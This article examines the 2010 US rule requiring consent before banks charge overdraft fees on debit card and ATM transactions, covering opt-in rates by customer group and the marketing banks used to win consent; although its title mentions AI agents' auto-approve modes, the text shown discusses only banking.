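# Overdraft Opt-In Rules: How Banks Persuaded Customers to Give Up a Protective Default, and What It Suggests for AI Agents' Auto-Approve Modes

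## What is overdraft coverage, and what did the 2010 rule change?

Overdraft coverage is a service in which a bank allows an overdraft, a payment larger than the customer's account balance, usually for a flat fee. Banks in the United States first offered it as an occasional favor to customers who had written a check for more than their balance. By the late 2000s, many banks had automated the decision and were enrolling most eligible customers without asking.

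Since the summer of 2010, US banks have needed a customer's consent, or "opt-in", before charging overdraft fees on ATM withdrawals and one-time debit card purchases (the "covered transactions"). If the customer does nothing, the bank may not charge those fees. The requirement is part of Regulation E, the federal regulation on electronic fund transfers. The Federal Reserve wrote the requirement, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011.

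### How an overdraft works

Suppose a customer with $5 in the account tries to buy $25 of groceries with a debit card. When the store requests authorization, the customer's bank has three options, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2014). It can decline the payment and charge nothing. It can move the missing $20 from a linked savings account, credit card or credit line, for a median fee of $10. Or it can advance the $20 itself, for a median fee of $35. Only the bank's own advance counts as an overdraft service under Regulation E. The rule's official text and commentary, the Federal Reserve's *Electronic Fund Transfers* (2009), exclude linked accounts and credit lines because customers must expressly agree to those anyway.

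The bank decides whether to make the advance. Most banks disclosed that they had no legal obligation to pay any overdraft. They generally did not assess a customer's credit at enrollment, though most checked from time to time that the account still qualified. The law professor Lauren Willis (2013) reports in *When Nudges Fail* that banks declined about a third of the transactions that would have overdrawn an account, and that they paid overdrafts for customers who made regular deposits. Regular deposits matter because the bank takes the overdrawn amount and the fee out of the next deposit before the customer can spend it. A customer who never brings the balance back to zero can lose the account, and other banks will not normally open a new one for someone with that history.

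The overdraft fee is typically the same for a cup of coffee as for a week's shopping. It averaged just over $26 in 2007. Some large banks charged more as a customer's overdrafts mounted, and some banks added a "sustained" fee if the account stayed below zero for several days. Each transaction can carry its own fee, so a single day can become expensive. Willis cites a newspaper's account of a customer who deposited a check and, before it cleared, bought a coffee, a few screws, a movie ticket and some other items, and was charged $238 in fees.

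An overdraft is in effect a short loan, so its price can be expressed as an annual rate. Medians collected by the federal deposit insurer, the FDIC (2008), give a typical case for 2006: a debit card overdraft of $20 and a fee of $27. If the customer repays after seven days, the calculation is:

27 × (365/7) / 20 ≈ 70.4, or about 7,000% a year.

The fee is 1.35 times the $20 loan, so if the loan lasts a week, the annual rate is about 7,000%. The rate depends heavily on the assumed term. The FDIC assumed two weeks and got 3,520%, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2008), an advocacy group; the same term gave 1,173% for a $60 cash withdrawal. Hardly anyone borrows $20 this way for a whole year, so the annual rate is useful mainly for comparison. Banks' own overdraft credit lines typically charged 18% a year at the time, or about seven cents on $20 for a week.

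Willis argues that the gap exists because most people who overdraw do not expect to. They don't set up the cheaper arrangement in advance or choose a bank by its overdraft fee, so banks have little competitive reason to lower the fee.

### Who paid before the rule

Overdraft fees on card payments were fairly new when the Federal Reserve addressed them. According to testimony to Congress, 80% of banks in 2004 still declined card purchases and cash withdrawals that exceeded the customer's balance, and charged no fee for declining them. The FDIC's survey a few years later found that 81% of banks with automated overdraft programs allowed such transactions to overdraw the account. Nearly 70% of the surveyed banks had started their automated programs after 2001.

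A small group of customers paid nearly all overdraft fees. In the FDIC's 2006 data, 75% of account holders did not overdraw during the year, and another 12% did so one to four times. The remaining 14% (the shares are rounded) overdrew five or more times and paid 93% of the fees. People in low-income zip codes were more likely to pay them. These account-level figures come from 39 banks, according to the FDIC's *Micro-Level Data* (2008), so they indicate a strong pattern rather than exact national shares.

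Banks had come to depend on overdraft fees. At the banks the FDIC studied, these fees made up 74.4% of service charges on deposit accounts and 24.8% of all income other than interest. Willis reports one industry consultant's estimate that customers spent $20 billion in 2009 on overdraft fees from cash machine and debit card transactions alone. According to *Bank Fees* (2008), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, average overdraft and insufficient-funds fees had risen by 10% or more since 2000, while monthly maintenance fees had fallen. Banks told the Federal Reserve that overdraft fees subsidized free checking, which would mean the 14% were covering part of the cost of everyone else's account.

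Because overdraft fees were concentrated among some customers, a protective rule would most help the same customers whose fees the banks could least afford to lose.

### Why the Federal Reserve chose an opt-in default

A default is a setting or rule that applies unless someone acts to change it. Inheritance law, for instance, divides the property of a person who leaves no will. Many legal defaults exist only because the law needs a rule for cases where the parties haven't chosen one. Willis reserves the term "policy default" for a default that regulators set to keep more people in the default position. Before 2010, banks usually enrolled customers in overdraft coverage by default. The Federal Reserve's 2010 rule reversed that default for the transactions it covered.

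In 2005 the banking agencies recommended, as a best practice, that banks get a customer's consent before providing overdraft coverage or, failing that, offer a clear way to opt out. By the FDIC's count, 75.1% of banks with automated programs let customers opt out, and 11.1% asked for consent first. But some banks put the right to opt out in a clause of the deposit agreement, where customers who did not expect to overdraw had little reason to look. In May 2008 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed a right to opt out of overdraft coverage for all types of payment, including checks.

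The Federal Reserve's January 2009 proposal, also titled *Electronic Fund Transfers* (2009), was narrower, dealing only with covered transactions, and it offered two versions without choosing between them. Under the opt-out version, a bank could charge fees until the customer objected, but it had to repeat the notice in every statement period in which it charged one. Under the opt-in version, it could not charge until the customer agreed, and one notice was enough. The Federal Reserve received more than 20,700 comments, about 16,000 of them form letters. Most of the industry wanted the opt-out version, while consumer groups, members of Congress and the great majority of individuals who wrote wanted opt-in.

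The Federal Reserve chose opt-in, reasoning first that "consumers are likely to adhere to the established default rule", and cited studies of automatic enrollment in workplace retirement plans. Under an opt-out rule, people who would rather have a purchase declined would keep paying overdraft fees because they never got around to objecting, whereas an opt-in rule would let them avoid those fees by doing nothing.

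It added that the fee often exceeded the overdraft, and that many people did not know a debit card could overdraw an account. In one poll, 48% of respondents wrongly believed that a cash machine would refuse a withdrawal that overdrew their account. It also noted that a small group paid most of the fees, and argued that an opt-in rule could best keep them out of "a harmful cycle of repeated overdrafts".

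Surveys of what customers wanted appeared to conflict. A survey for the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, found that 80% would prefer the bank to decline a $5 purchase that would trigger a $34 fee. The American Bankers Association found that 96% of people who had paid an overdraft fee in the past year had wanted the payment covered. These findings can both be true because the first question was about a small purchase not yet made, while the second was about payments already made, and its reported result was not limited to card purchases. The Federal Reserve relied on its own interviews, in which many participants preferred a declined card payment to a fee. It accepted that some people would be better off with coverage for an occasional emergency, but noted that they could opt in after a payment was first declined.

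It is less clear how many people the Federal Reserve expected to stay in the default. Willis reads the rule as a full policy default, meant to reduce fees by keeping frequent overdrafters out of the program. The passages on inertia and on the cycle of overdrafts support that reading. But the Federal Reserve (2009) emphasized choice when it announced the rule, and its chairman, Ben Bernanke, said that account holders would be able to make "informed decisions" about signing up. If the goal was to keep frequent overdrafters out, the rule failed if many of them enrolled, but if the goal was informed choice, its success would depend on how well they understood what they were agreeing to.

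### What the rule required

Under the final rule of November 2009, a bank may still pay a covered transaction that overdraws the account of a customer who has not opted in, and it may recover the amount it advanced, but it may not charge a fee for the service. The ban includes daily and sustained overdraft fees. Opting in does not guarantee coverage, because the bank may still decline transactions at its discretion.

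The overdraft rule contains both what Willis calls altering rules, which govern how a person may leave a default, and framing rules, which govern how firms present the choice.

The main framing rule concerns the notice. Before a customer can opt in, the bank must supply a written description of the service, separate from all other information and close in form to a model that the Federal Reserve published as form A-9. (The notice can be electronic if the customer agrees.) It has to give:

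- the kinds of transaction that can trigger a fee;
- the amount of the fee, or the maximum if it varies;
- the most fees the bank will charge in a day, or the fact that there is no limit;
- the ways to consent;
- any linked account or credit line the bank offers instead, which the model form says "may be less expensive".

Consumer groups also wanted a table of annual rates. The Federal Reserve refused because the table would lengthen the form and because people in its credit card tests had understood costs in dollars better. The notice may contain only the required content and a few permitted additions. But banks could still describe their overdraft programs in a separate document, and the Federal Reserve confirmed in its clarifications in the Federal Register (2010) that they could send it in the same mailing. Sales material outside the notice was therefore subject only to the more general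 rules on advertising and on unfair or deceptive practices.

The central altering rule is that consent must be affirmative. A customer can give it by mail, by telephone, online or in a branch. A sentence in the account agreement does not count, and neither does a box the bank has ticked in advance. The customer's signature or tick must be for this consent alone.

After a customer opts in, the bank must confirm the choice in writing and tell the customer that it can be revoked. Under the 2010 clarifications, the bank may charge only for transactions it pays after mailing or handing over that confirmation. Consumer groups had asked for a five-business-day wait so that people could reconsider. The Federal Reserve rejected the wait because some customers would opt in only at the moment they needed the money.

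Banks must give customers who decline coverage the same account as those who opt in, with the same fees, interest rates, minimum balance, type of card and features such as online bill payment. The Federal Reserve worried that a bank might offer free checking to customers who opted in and charge the rest a monthly fee. People who wrongly assumed they would never overdraw would take the free account and could end up paying far more. For a similar reason, a bank may not refuse to cover a customer's checks because the customer declined coverage for card payments.

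Banks also asked for exceptions. A bank may approve a card purchase when the customer has enough money, but a check may then clear before the store collects, leaving too little in the account. Card-network rules still require the bank to pay, and the industry argued that banks should be able to charge an overdraft fee in such cases. The Federal Reserve allowed no exception, reasoning that people who had not opted in would expect no fee and that banks were better placed to fix the delays in their own systems.

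Consent lasts until the customer revokes it or the bank ends the service. Any holder of a joint account can opt in for all of them, and any holder can revoke. Consumer advocates wanted later statements to remind customers of their right to revoke, much like the repeated notice in the opt-out version. The Federal Reserve thought this was unnecessary for people who had actively chosen the service, so under this rule a customer who opts in gets no further notice of that right, even after paying repeated fees.

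Banks had to comply with the rule starting July 1, 2010. For accounts opened from that day on, a bank needed consent before charging its first fee on a covered transaction. For older accounts, it could keep charging without consent until August 15, 2010, which gave existing customers time to arrange a credit line or link a savings account. The industry had suggested applying opt-in only to new accounts. By one estimate, 14% of customers left their bank each year, so under that plan most people would have gone without the protection for years.

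### Why checks and recurring payments stayed outside

The rule does not cover checks, recurring debit card payments, or transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries many bill payments. These are treated differently because of what a refusal costs the customer. When a bank declines a card at the till, the customer leaves without the goods but pays no fee. When it returns a check unpaid, it usually charges an NSF ("non-sufficient funds") fee as large as the overdraft fee. The merchant may add its own charge, $25 on average in one survey, so the customer can end up paying less if the bank covers the check as an overdraft.

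Customers saw it similarly. In the interviews of late 2008, most participants said they would probably keep overdraft coverage if opting out meant their checks would bounce. Half said they would consider opting out if the choice applied only to cash withdrawals and one-time card purchases. Participants tended to use checks and recurring payments for rent, utilities and other important bills, and cards for purchases they could put off.

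The boundary makes the rule harder to understand, since a customer who never opts in can still pay overdraft fees. The 2010 clarifications give the example of an account that holds $50. The bank posts a $60 card purchase, which it had to pay because the final amount was higher than the amount it had authorized, and then a $40 check. It may not charge a fee for the card purchase, but it may charge $20 for the check, even though the $50 would have covered the check without the card purchase. It may charge another $20 if the account is still overdrawn on the fifth day.

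### Early consent and the compulsory choice

Two permissions in the official commentary had a large bearing on how customers would meet the new default.

The Federal Reserve published the rule on November 17, 2009, and let banks seek consent before July 1, 2010, as long as they followed the rest of the rule. Banks therefore had almost nine months to approach existing customers before fees without consent had to stop on August 15, 2010. Customers who agreed during that time went from the bank's old default to having opted in without ever being under the new protective default.

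The rule also let a bank require new customers to state, as a step in opening an account, whether they wanted overdraft coverage for covered transactions. If an applicant left the form blank, the bank had to treat that as a no. But a bank that insisted on an answer could remove the effect of inertia, because saying no then took a tick or a signature, just as saying yes did. The studies that the Federal Reserve relied on described people who keep the default by doing nothing, an option these applicants didn't have.

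Some consumer groups warned that banks would steer people toward opting in to overdraft coverage. In response, the Federal Reserve added a comment that a bank may not give applicants a more limited account than the one they applied for because they declined coverage. The Federal Reserve understood that banks wanted customers to opt in. It decided not to require a toll-free number for opting in because banks already had "an incentive to make it easy".

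## Who opted in?

Most customers did not opt in to overdraft fees on covered transactions. At a group of large banks that the CFPB studied, 15.2% of accounts had opted in by December 2010, about four months after the final deadline. But the customers who stood to gain most from the new default gave it up most often. The opt-in rate was 11.3% among accounts with no recent overdraft or returned payment and 44.7% among those with the most.

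### The banks behind the figures

The CFPB (2013) collected data for 2010 and 2011 from a few large banks that it supervised but did not name. Riese (2013), responding to the study for the American Bankers Association, counted nine. Together the banks held a substantial share of US checking deposits, but the CFPB cautioned that they did not represent the whole market. Each had at least $10 billion in assets, and the group included no credit unions or thrifts.

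To group accounts by past overdrafts, the CFPB counted each account's overdraft and NSF "items" from January to June 2010. An item is any payment that exceeded the available balance, whether the bank paid it or returned it, so the count includes checks and other payments outside the consent rule. Because the count ends before banks had to comply with that rule, customers' decisions to opt in are unlikely to have affected it much.

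The figures count accounts rather than people. Many households have more than one checking account, and a little-used second account counts as much as the one that receives the salary. Some banks also did not offer opt-in on certain types of account. Those accounts still count as not opted in, so the rates may be slightly too low.

### Opt-in by past overdrafts

The CFPB published the opt-in rate for each group of accounts and, in a footnote, each group's share of all accounts. Multiplying the two gives the make-up of the accounts that opted in, which the study left out.

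| Items, January–June 2010 | Share of all accounts | Opted in by December 2010 | Opted-in accounts per 1,000 accounts | Share of opted-in accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% | 92 | 60% |
| 1–3 | 10.3% | 27.1% | 28 | 18% |
| 4–10 | 5.6% | 34.6% | 19 | 13% |
| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% | 14 | 9% |
| All accounts | 100% | 15.2% | 153 | 100% |

The first three columns are the CFPB's, and the last two follow from them. (Rounding explains why the total is 153 and not 152.)

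Out of every 1,000 accounts, 31 belonged to heavy overdrafters, those with more than 10 items in the six months. These customers were the most likely to opt in, but only 14 of the 31 did. Another 92 accounts were opted in although they had no recent items, so most of the people who opted in were not heavy overdrafters.

Riese called the high opt-in rate among heavy overdrafters "compelling evidence that consumers value overdraft protection", but 55.3% of the same group had not opted in. Riese also said that customers were exercising a choice in the 83.9% of accounts that had not opted in by the end of 2011. Some surely were, but others stayed in the default because they never read the bank's letter.

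Counting accounts understates how much overdraft activity the opted-in group accounted for, because a few accounts produced most of the items. A rough calculation shows the difference. Assume that accounts in the 1–3 group averaged 2 items and those in the 4–10 group 6.5, a little below the midpoint because low counts are usually more common. For the heavy overdrafters, assume 21.5 items, the average that the CFPB reported for those who did not opt in. Then, per 1,000 accounts:

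- all accounts: (103 × 2) + (56 × 6.5) + (31 × 21.5) ≈ 1,237 items;
- opted-in accounts: (27.9 × 2) + (19.4 × 6.5) + (13.9 × 21.5) ≈ 480 items.

On these assumptions, the 15% of accounts that opted in produced about 39% of past overdraft activity. Fourteen heavy overdrafters produced more than 60% of that group's activity, while another 92 of its accounts had no recent overdraft items.

This calculation is an illustration, not a CFPB finding. Its least certain input is the figure of 21.5 items, because the heavy overdrafters who opted in may have overdrawn more often than those who did not. If those who opted in averaged 30 items, the share would rise from 39% to 44%. The 39% also does not measure how much fee income the banks kept, because many of the items fell outside the consent rule. In the FDIC's 2006 data, debit card purchases made up 41% of overdraft and NSF transactions at banks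 with automated programs.

### Later records from the same banks

CFPB researchers then examined individual account records. In *Data Point*, Bakker, Kelly and colleagues (2014) used data up to June 2012 on about two million active accounts at the same large banks, and found that 14.3% had opted in. Over a year, 54.4% of the opted-in accounts had no overdrafts and 17.8% had more than 10. The 17.8% is higher than the 9% in the table partly because it covers a period twice as long. The overdrafts were also counted after customers opted in, so the figures reflect both the kind of customer who opted in and the effect of opting in, which Bakker and colleagues did not try to separate.

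An industry survey found a similar pattern. The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade association for small banks, surveyed 3,000 account holders online in September 2011. Of those who said they had opted in, 51.2% had paid an overdraft fee in the past year, compared with 13.7% of those who said they had not opted in (ICBA, 2012).

Some respondents to the same survey may not have understood the choice. Of the 16.4% who had opted in to coverage for card payments, almost a third had refused it for checks. ICBA noted that this group was only 5.3% of all respondents, and took that as a sign that most people understood their options. Most participants in the Federal Reserve's interviews preferred the reverse combination. Some of the group may have had good reasons for their choice, and others may have misread the questions.

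In *Data Point*, Low, Nagypál and colleagues (2017) defined frequent overdrafters as accounts with more than 10 overdraft or NSF items in a year. This is looser than the definition of heavy overdrafters, which requires more than 10 in six months. Of the frequent overdrafters, 30.5% had opted in, compared with 12.2% of other accounts. Frequent overdrafters were 9.1% of all accounts, so they made up about a fifth of those that had opted in. Heavy overdrafters were also a minority of opted-in accounts, and most of them had not opted in either.

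Low and colleagues also compared frequent overdrafters who had opted in with those who had not, and found them much alike. The median credit score was 571 for those who had opted in and 573 for those who had not. Median end-of-day balances were $312 and $304, and both groups made between 26 and 28 debit card purchases a month. The opted-in group had somewhat higher monthly deposits, $2,643 compared with $2,211.

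The researchers sorted frequent overdrafters into six groups, mainly by credit score, deposits and how regularly they overdrew. Opt-in rates ranged only from 24.5% to 37.9% across the groups, and the group that overdrew most, with a median of 43 items a year, had the highest rate. Among frequent overdrafters, the finances measured in these records did little to explain who opted in.

### Differences between banks

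Opt-in rates varied far more from bank to bank. The CFPB reported one average for the two banks with the highest rates, another for the two with the lowest, and an overall average weighted by each bank's number of accounts. The banks in each pair may differ by date and type of account.

| Accounts | Two highest banks | Overall average | Two lowest banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy overdrafters, end of 2010 | 65.6% | 44.7% | 16.2% |
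| Other accounts at those banks, end of 2010 | 20.3% | 14.3% | 3.2% |
| All accounts, end of 2011 | 24.8% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| Accounts opened during 2011 | 44.5% | 22.3% | 13.2% |

(A footnote in the study gives 21.4% as the overall rate for the end of 2011, which conflicts with the 16.1% in its text and chart.)

Heavy overdrafters opted in at several times the rate of other customers, both at the banks where they opted in most and at those where they opted in least. But a customer's bank could matter as much as their overdraft history. At the two banks where heavy overdrafters opted in most, 20.3% of other customers opted in, a higher rate than among heavy overdrafters at the two lowest banks. Heavy overdrafters' opt-in rate was 55 percentage points higher at the highest bank than at the lowest.

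The CFPB thought banks' own practices probably explained a substantial part of the variation in opt-in rates, though it acknowledged that differences between banks' customers could in theory account for the variation. The spread in rates among new customers suggested to the CFPB that banks were "describing or selling overdraft options differently", and it noted that the spread among heavy overdrafters might reflect known differences in marketing.

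The comparison among heavy overdrafters is more persuasive because it holds past overdrafts roughly constant, but banks also differed in other ways, such as how many overdraft fees they would charge in a day and how many customers had linked a savings account that would cover a shortfall. The data are therefore strong evidence that the bank mattered, but they don't prove how much of the gap came from selling. Outside the published ranges, TCF, which the CFPB later sued over its sales methods, reached an opt-in rate of 66%.

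### New and existing accounts

Customers who opened an account after the rule took effect were more likely to opt in than those who already had one. At the end of 2011, the rate was 22.3% for accounts opened that year and 16.1% for all accounts, including the new ones, so the rate for older accounts must have been lower still. The highest rate for new accounts at any bank was nearly eight times the lowest, and at some of the banks the rate for new accounts passed 50% in 2012.

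The CFPB attributed the difference between new and existing customers to the setting in which they were asked. New customers usually opened their accounts in a branch, where an employee could get an answer as part of the process. Existing customers were asked through a message on a statement or in other marketing, and they stayed in the default if they ignored it, so inertia protected mainly them.

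Differences between customers may explain part of the gap. In the records Low and colleagues used, the median account with no overdrafts was more than five years old, while the median account with more than 20 overdraft items a year was less than three years old. New accounts probably included more people who were likely to overdraw, and such people opted in more often in general. The CFPB did not publish opt-in rates for new accounts by overdraft history, which would have shown how much this mattered.

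Bakker and colleagues found that customers very rarely changed their opt-in status. Riese reported a survey of banks in which only 3.1% of customers who had used overdraft coverage more than six times in a year went on to revoke their consent.

### Why published rates ran from 16% to 60%

Trade associations published very different opt-in rates in these years. The Consumer Bankers Association reported 16% in October 2011, across 18 member banks that offered the coverage. That is almost the same as the CFPB's 16.1%, though some banks may have been in both samples. In June 2012 the Independent Community Bankers of America reported about 60%. Both associations' rates can be accurate, because the associations averaged different things over different banks.

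The 60% comes from the association's survey of 575 small banks. About 41% of them did not offer overdraft coverage for card purchases and cash withdrawals, so their customers had nothing to opt in to. Among the banks that did offer it, 178 gave an opt-in rate for existing customers, which averaged 57.1%, and 187 gave one for new customers, which averaged 62.4%.

Those averages counted each bank equally, whatever its size. If 80% of customers opt in at a bank with 1,000 customers and 20% opt in at a bank with 20,000, the average of the two rates is 50%, but only 23% of all the customers have opted in. Smaller banks do seem to have had higher opt-in rates. In the American Bankers Association's survey of 123 mostly small and midsize banks, the rate was 34.4% overall, but 45.1% at banks with less than $500 million in assets and 29.5% at those with $500 million to $9.9 billion. The CFPB's rate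 for large banks was lower still, at 16.1%, although the surveys used different methods.

In a footnote, ICBA averaged over all 575 banks and got lower figures of 17.6% for existing customers and about 20% for new ones. These are too low because they count every bank that gave no rate as zero, even though many of those banks offered the coverage. If the banks that offered coverage but gave no rate resembled the ones that answered, the figure for existing customers would be about 34% (59.3% of banks offering coverage × 57.1% opting in). That is close to the American Bankers Association's result, but it still weights small and large banks equally.

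In ICBA's consumer survey, only 14.7% of people who used a community bank said they had opted in, and another 7.6% were not sure. Differences in bank size could explain some of the gap between these answers and the banks' own figures. Some customers may also have opted in without realizing or remembering it.

Other surveys of the public found higher opt-in rates. *Banks Collect Overdraft Opt-ins Through Misleading Marketing* (2011), a release from the Center for Responsible Lending, put the rate at 33%. The American Bankers Association's telephone poll on August 14 and 15, 2010, as the final deadline arrived, found 46%. But that figure included people who only planned to opt in, according to American Banker's *46% Of Bank Customers Choosing Debit-Overdraft Protection, ABA Says*. The article also said that most of the new programs required a linked savings or credit card account. Linked accounts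 fall outside the consent rule, so the article confused the two kinds of coverage, and some of the people polled may have done the same.

The highest figure came from Moebs Services, an economic research firm. According to American Banker's *One year after Reg E opt-in rule, 77% have signed on* (2011), the firm found that 77% of checking account users, or more than 100 million people, had opted in. It also found that 97.7% of institutions offered overdrafts on debit cards, while ICBA's survey found that 59.3% of small banks did. The 77% is hard to reconcile with the CFPB's data, because only about one in six accounts had opted in at the large banks it studied, which held a substantial share of the country's deposits.

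The opt-in rate of around 15% at large banks in 2010 to 2012 is well supported because it comes from the banks' own records. The rate at small banks is much less certain. It was probably higher at those that offered the coverage, but the surveys do not show by how much.

All of these figures are old. The CFPB's researchers used account records that end in June 2012. When the agency returned to overdraft fees at small institutions in the 2020s, it still relied on data from 2014, according to Banking Exchange's *CFPB Criticizes Smaller Banks for ‘Dependency’ on Overdraft Fees*. The CFPB conceded that the data might not reflect current practice, but called them the most detailed anyone had collected on overdrafts at such institutions. The rates from 2010 to 2012 show how customers first responded to the rule, and the share of customers now opted in could be quite different.

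## How did banks persuade customers to opt in?

Banks made it easy to opt in and tiring to keep refusing. They also described opting in as a free way to keep coverage customers already had, and gave them a deadline. Most of these methods were lawful, and each weakened or reversed one of the reasons people normally stick with a default.

Willis sorts these forces into three classes. The first is practical obstacles, which arise because leaving takes effort, the procedure is confusing, or people don't know they can leave. The second is biases, such as weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The third affects what people want, because they take the default as advice or get used to it. Several of these forces appear in retirement saving, which the Federal Reserve used as a precedent for the overdraft rule. When Jeffrey Brown and colleagues asked employees why they had stayed in a retirement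 plan's default, 37.9% said they had never got around to choosing, 20% believed their employer endorsed it, and 19% did not know they could leave.

Companies use the same forces when they set the default themselves. When US telephone companies sold a wire-maintenance plan as an extra, 44% of customers bought it, but more than 80% kept it when the plan was included unless they removed it.

But a default has little power without these forces. Willis describes an experiment by Julie Agnew and colleagues in which leaving the default was easy, free and obvious. Participants had to decide on the spot, had spent no time in the default and had no reason to read it as advice. The default had little or no effect on what they chose. Willis argues that banks similarly weakened the forces that kept customers in the overdraft default, then made several of them favor opting in.

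Willis's evidence for this includes flyers, forms and web pages, which prove what particular banks told their customers. It also includes anecdotes from customers and bank employees, many of them published by the consumer blog Consumerist and several about Chase. These show that a practice occurred, but not how often. Willis documents the banks' methods and explains how each could work, but does not measure how much any of them raised the opt-in rate.

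### Effort and repeated requests

Leaving a default usually takes some time, and people who expect little benefit won't bother, so banks made opting in almost effortless for existing customers. They mailed prepaid, pre-addressed reply cards on which customers only had to tick a box. Some customers could consent by pressing a button on a cash machine. Banks also telephoned customers who often overdrew, or raised the subject when they came into a branch for something else. One Chase customer reported being met at a cash machine by an employee whose job was to promote overdraft coverage.

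Banks could require new customers to accept or decline overdraft coverage before opening an account. When a bank did this, accepting and declining took the same effort. Some banks did something similar with existing customers online. In the summer of 2010, customers reported that a screen about overdraft coverage appeared when they logged in, and that they had to accept or decline before they could reach their accounts.

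Customers who declined on one screen could still get letters, emails and further screens asking them to opt in. Employees at one bank raised the subject each time a customer who had not opted in called about something else, according to the Center for Responsible Lending's *Do consumers really want high cost bank overdraft fees debit cards*. A customer could end the requests by saying yes once. In Willis's view, this made staying in the default more burdensome than leaving it.

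Some banks also offered opted-in customers more time to cover a purchase. In a flyer, SharePlus Federal Bank told them they had until the end of the business day to deposit the money, and warned that customers who did not opt in might need to make deposits "well in advance". Chase and TD Bank advertised the same benefit. Willis considers this a plain violation of the requirement to give both groups the same account terms. A bank could answer that the extra time is part of the overdraft service, because a customer whose purchase is declined has no overdraft to repay.

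Consultants advised banks to focus on the customers who paid the most fees. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Groups' Comments to the CPFB* (2012), three advocacy groups quoted consultants who had told banks, "if they are in the top 29% of abusers, call them". The consultants also recommended offering gifts and cash to these customers, whom they called the "most profitable fee group". The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Overdraft Racket Continues* cites a newspaper report that more than 200 banks had paid $199 each to attend one consultant's online seminar on overdraft programs. The number of banks that followed the consultants' advice is unknown.

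Opt-in rates at one large bank fit this targeting. By November 2010, according to figures Willis cites, 53% of its existing customers who had overdrawn ten or more times a year had opted in, compared with 21% of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. But frequent overdrafters may also have wanted the coverage more.

A survey from before the rule took effect supports that explanation. The marketing firm ACTON questioned nearly 1,300 consumers in February and March 2010 and found that 58% of all customers would give up the coverage, but the vast majority of regular users would keep it, according to American Banker's *Overdrafts Demise May Be Overblown*. ACTON concluded that about 73% of banks' overdraft business was safe.

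The firm had an interest in telling banks that good marketing could save this income, and survey respondents don't always do what they say they will. Still, the finding suggests that many regular users were already inclined to opt in. It also suggests that the default still had some effect, because most heavy overdrafters at the large banks in the CFPB's study had not opted in by December 2010, after months of marketing.

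### Loss aversion

People tend to mind losing something more than they value gaining it. This usually favors a default, because people see the default as what they already have. The overdraft default lacked this advantage with existing customers, because banks could ask for their consent while they still had the old coverage and truthfully say they would lose it unless they acted.

Banks built their advertising around this point. 6abc's *Consumer Reports* (2010), published as the rule was taking effect, gave several examples. SunTrust told customers that it took only a moment "to stay protected", and Chase urged them not to "lose the convenience of this important feature". In a news report quoted by Willis, one bank employee said that customers would almost always agree if told that opting in would keep their account "exactly the way it is now". That is one person's impression, but it clearly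 describes how the method was meant to work.

The same language stayed in use after it was no longer accurate. Nearly three years after the rule took effect, Chase still told customers on a web page that their checking account "has a feature" called debit card overdraft coverage, and that there was no fee to "keep" it. By then, an account had this coverage only if the customer had opted in.

The regulation's wording also helped the banks. It calls overdraft coverage a "service" that customers "opt in" to, which makes consent sound like gaining something. Willis points out that the same act could be described as giving up a legal protection.

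The order of the options may have mattered too. One explanation of loss aversion is that people think of more reasons for whichever option they consider first, and they normally start with what they have. Banks described the benefits of coverage before they mentioned the default. Their forms then put "yes" above "no", reversing the order on the Federal Reserve's model form.

### Delay and the start date

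People often put off a choice that seems difficult, which keeps them in the default. Banks countered this by presenting the rule's start date as a deadline for opting in. Willis reproduces an example from a credit union's home page.

The date mattered in one respect, because most banks stopped paying these overdrafts once they could no longer charge for them without consent. But customers could opt in at any time afterward, so someone who was unsure could safely wait unless a declined payment would cause serious trouble.

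To overcome delay, marketing firms also advised banks to offer gifts or cash to past frequent overdrafters who returned the form, whichever box they ticked. The reward could look neutral because it did not depend on opting in. But customers who never replied stayed opted out by default, so any reply gave the bank at least a chance of consent.

A related force is omission bias, the tendency to blame oneself more for harm caused by acting than by doing nothing. Willis gives the example of parents who know that leaving a child unvaccinated is the greater risk, but still refuse the vaccine because they would feel responsible if it caused harm. This bias should have made customers more likely to ignore the bank's letter about overdrafts.

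Customers who were content with the default did not need to reply, but banks made silence look like a mistake. "We need to hear from you", one notice read, "to avoid any interruptions in how we service your account". A credit union headed its letter "Urgent notice" and told customers that it needed their signature.

The Federal Reserve's model form similarly suggested that everyone had to tick a box, because it had one for accepting coverage and another for declining it. The official commentary let banks leave out the second box. A form with only a "yes" box would have made it clearer that customers could decline by doing nothing.

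### Free consent and later fees

People usually give less weight to costs and benefits that are distant or uncertain. This keeps many workers from saving for retirement, because the loss of income is immediate and the pension is years away. The same tendency favored opting in to overdraft coverage, because customers got reassurance at once, while the fees would come later, if at all.

Banks emphasized that opting in cost nothing. Capital One told its customers, "Opting in is free and easy." This was literally true, since the bank charged a fee only when it paid an overdraft. But Willis cites research that people tend to accept free offers without considering later costs. In focus groups by Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and advocacy organization, many people also thought that choosing the bank's "protection" meant they would not pay an overdraft fee.

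The benefits, by contrast, were easy to picture, because banks described customers who needed a prescription or a car repair, or who might otherwise be stranded at a gas station. The Columbia Journalism Review retells a New York Times story about an architect who was tired of paying overdraft fees. His bank's representative warned him that a gas station might place a hold on his account, which would stop him from filling his tank even if he had enough money to pay for it. The architect thought the representative had been briefed to say this and was "trying it out on me".

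Banks did not promise to help in such emergencies and could still refuse any overdraft, so a customer who opted in for peace of mind could have a card declined at the pharmacy.

The fees were much harder to picture. Cash machines and card terminals generally gave no warning of an overdraft fee. Customers could not always tell how much money they had available, because deposits took time to clear and banks could place holds or change the order of payments. The Pew Center on the States' *Overdraft America* (2012) found that 90% of people who had paid an overdraft fee said they had overdrawn by mistake. People most often found out from an account statement, which could arrive days or weeks later.

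People tend to give future savings less weight than immediate effort, which discouraged customers who had opted in from revoking their consent. Revoking it would also save them money only if they overdrew again, which few expected to do. This may help explain why CFPB researchers found that customers very rarely changed their opt-in status.

### Implied advice and experience

People often take a default as a recommendation, especially if they think a government or an employer chose it for their benefit. Customers could have seen the overdraft default this way, since the Federal Reserve had chosen it to protect them. But they first had to know which option was the default, and the model form did not identify it.

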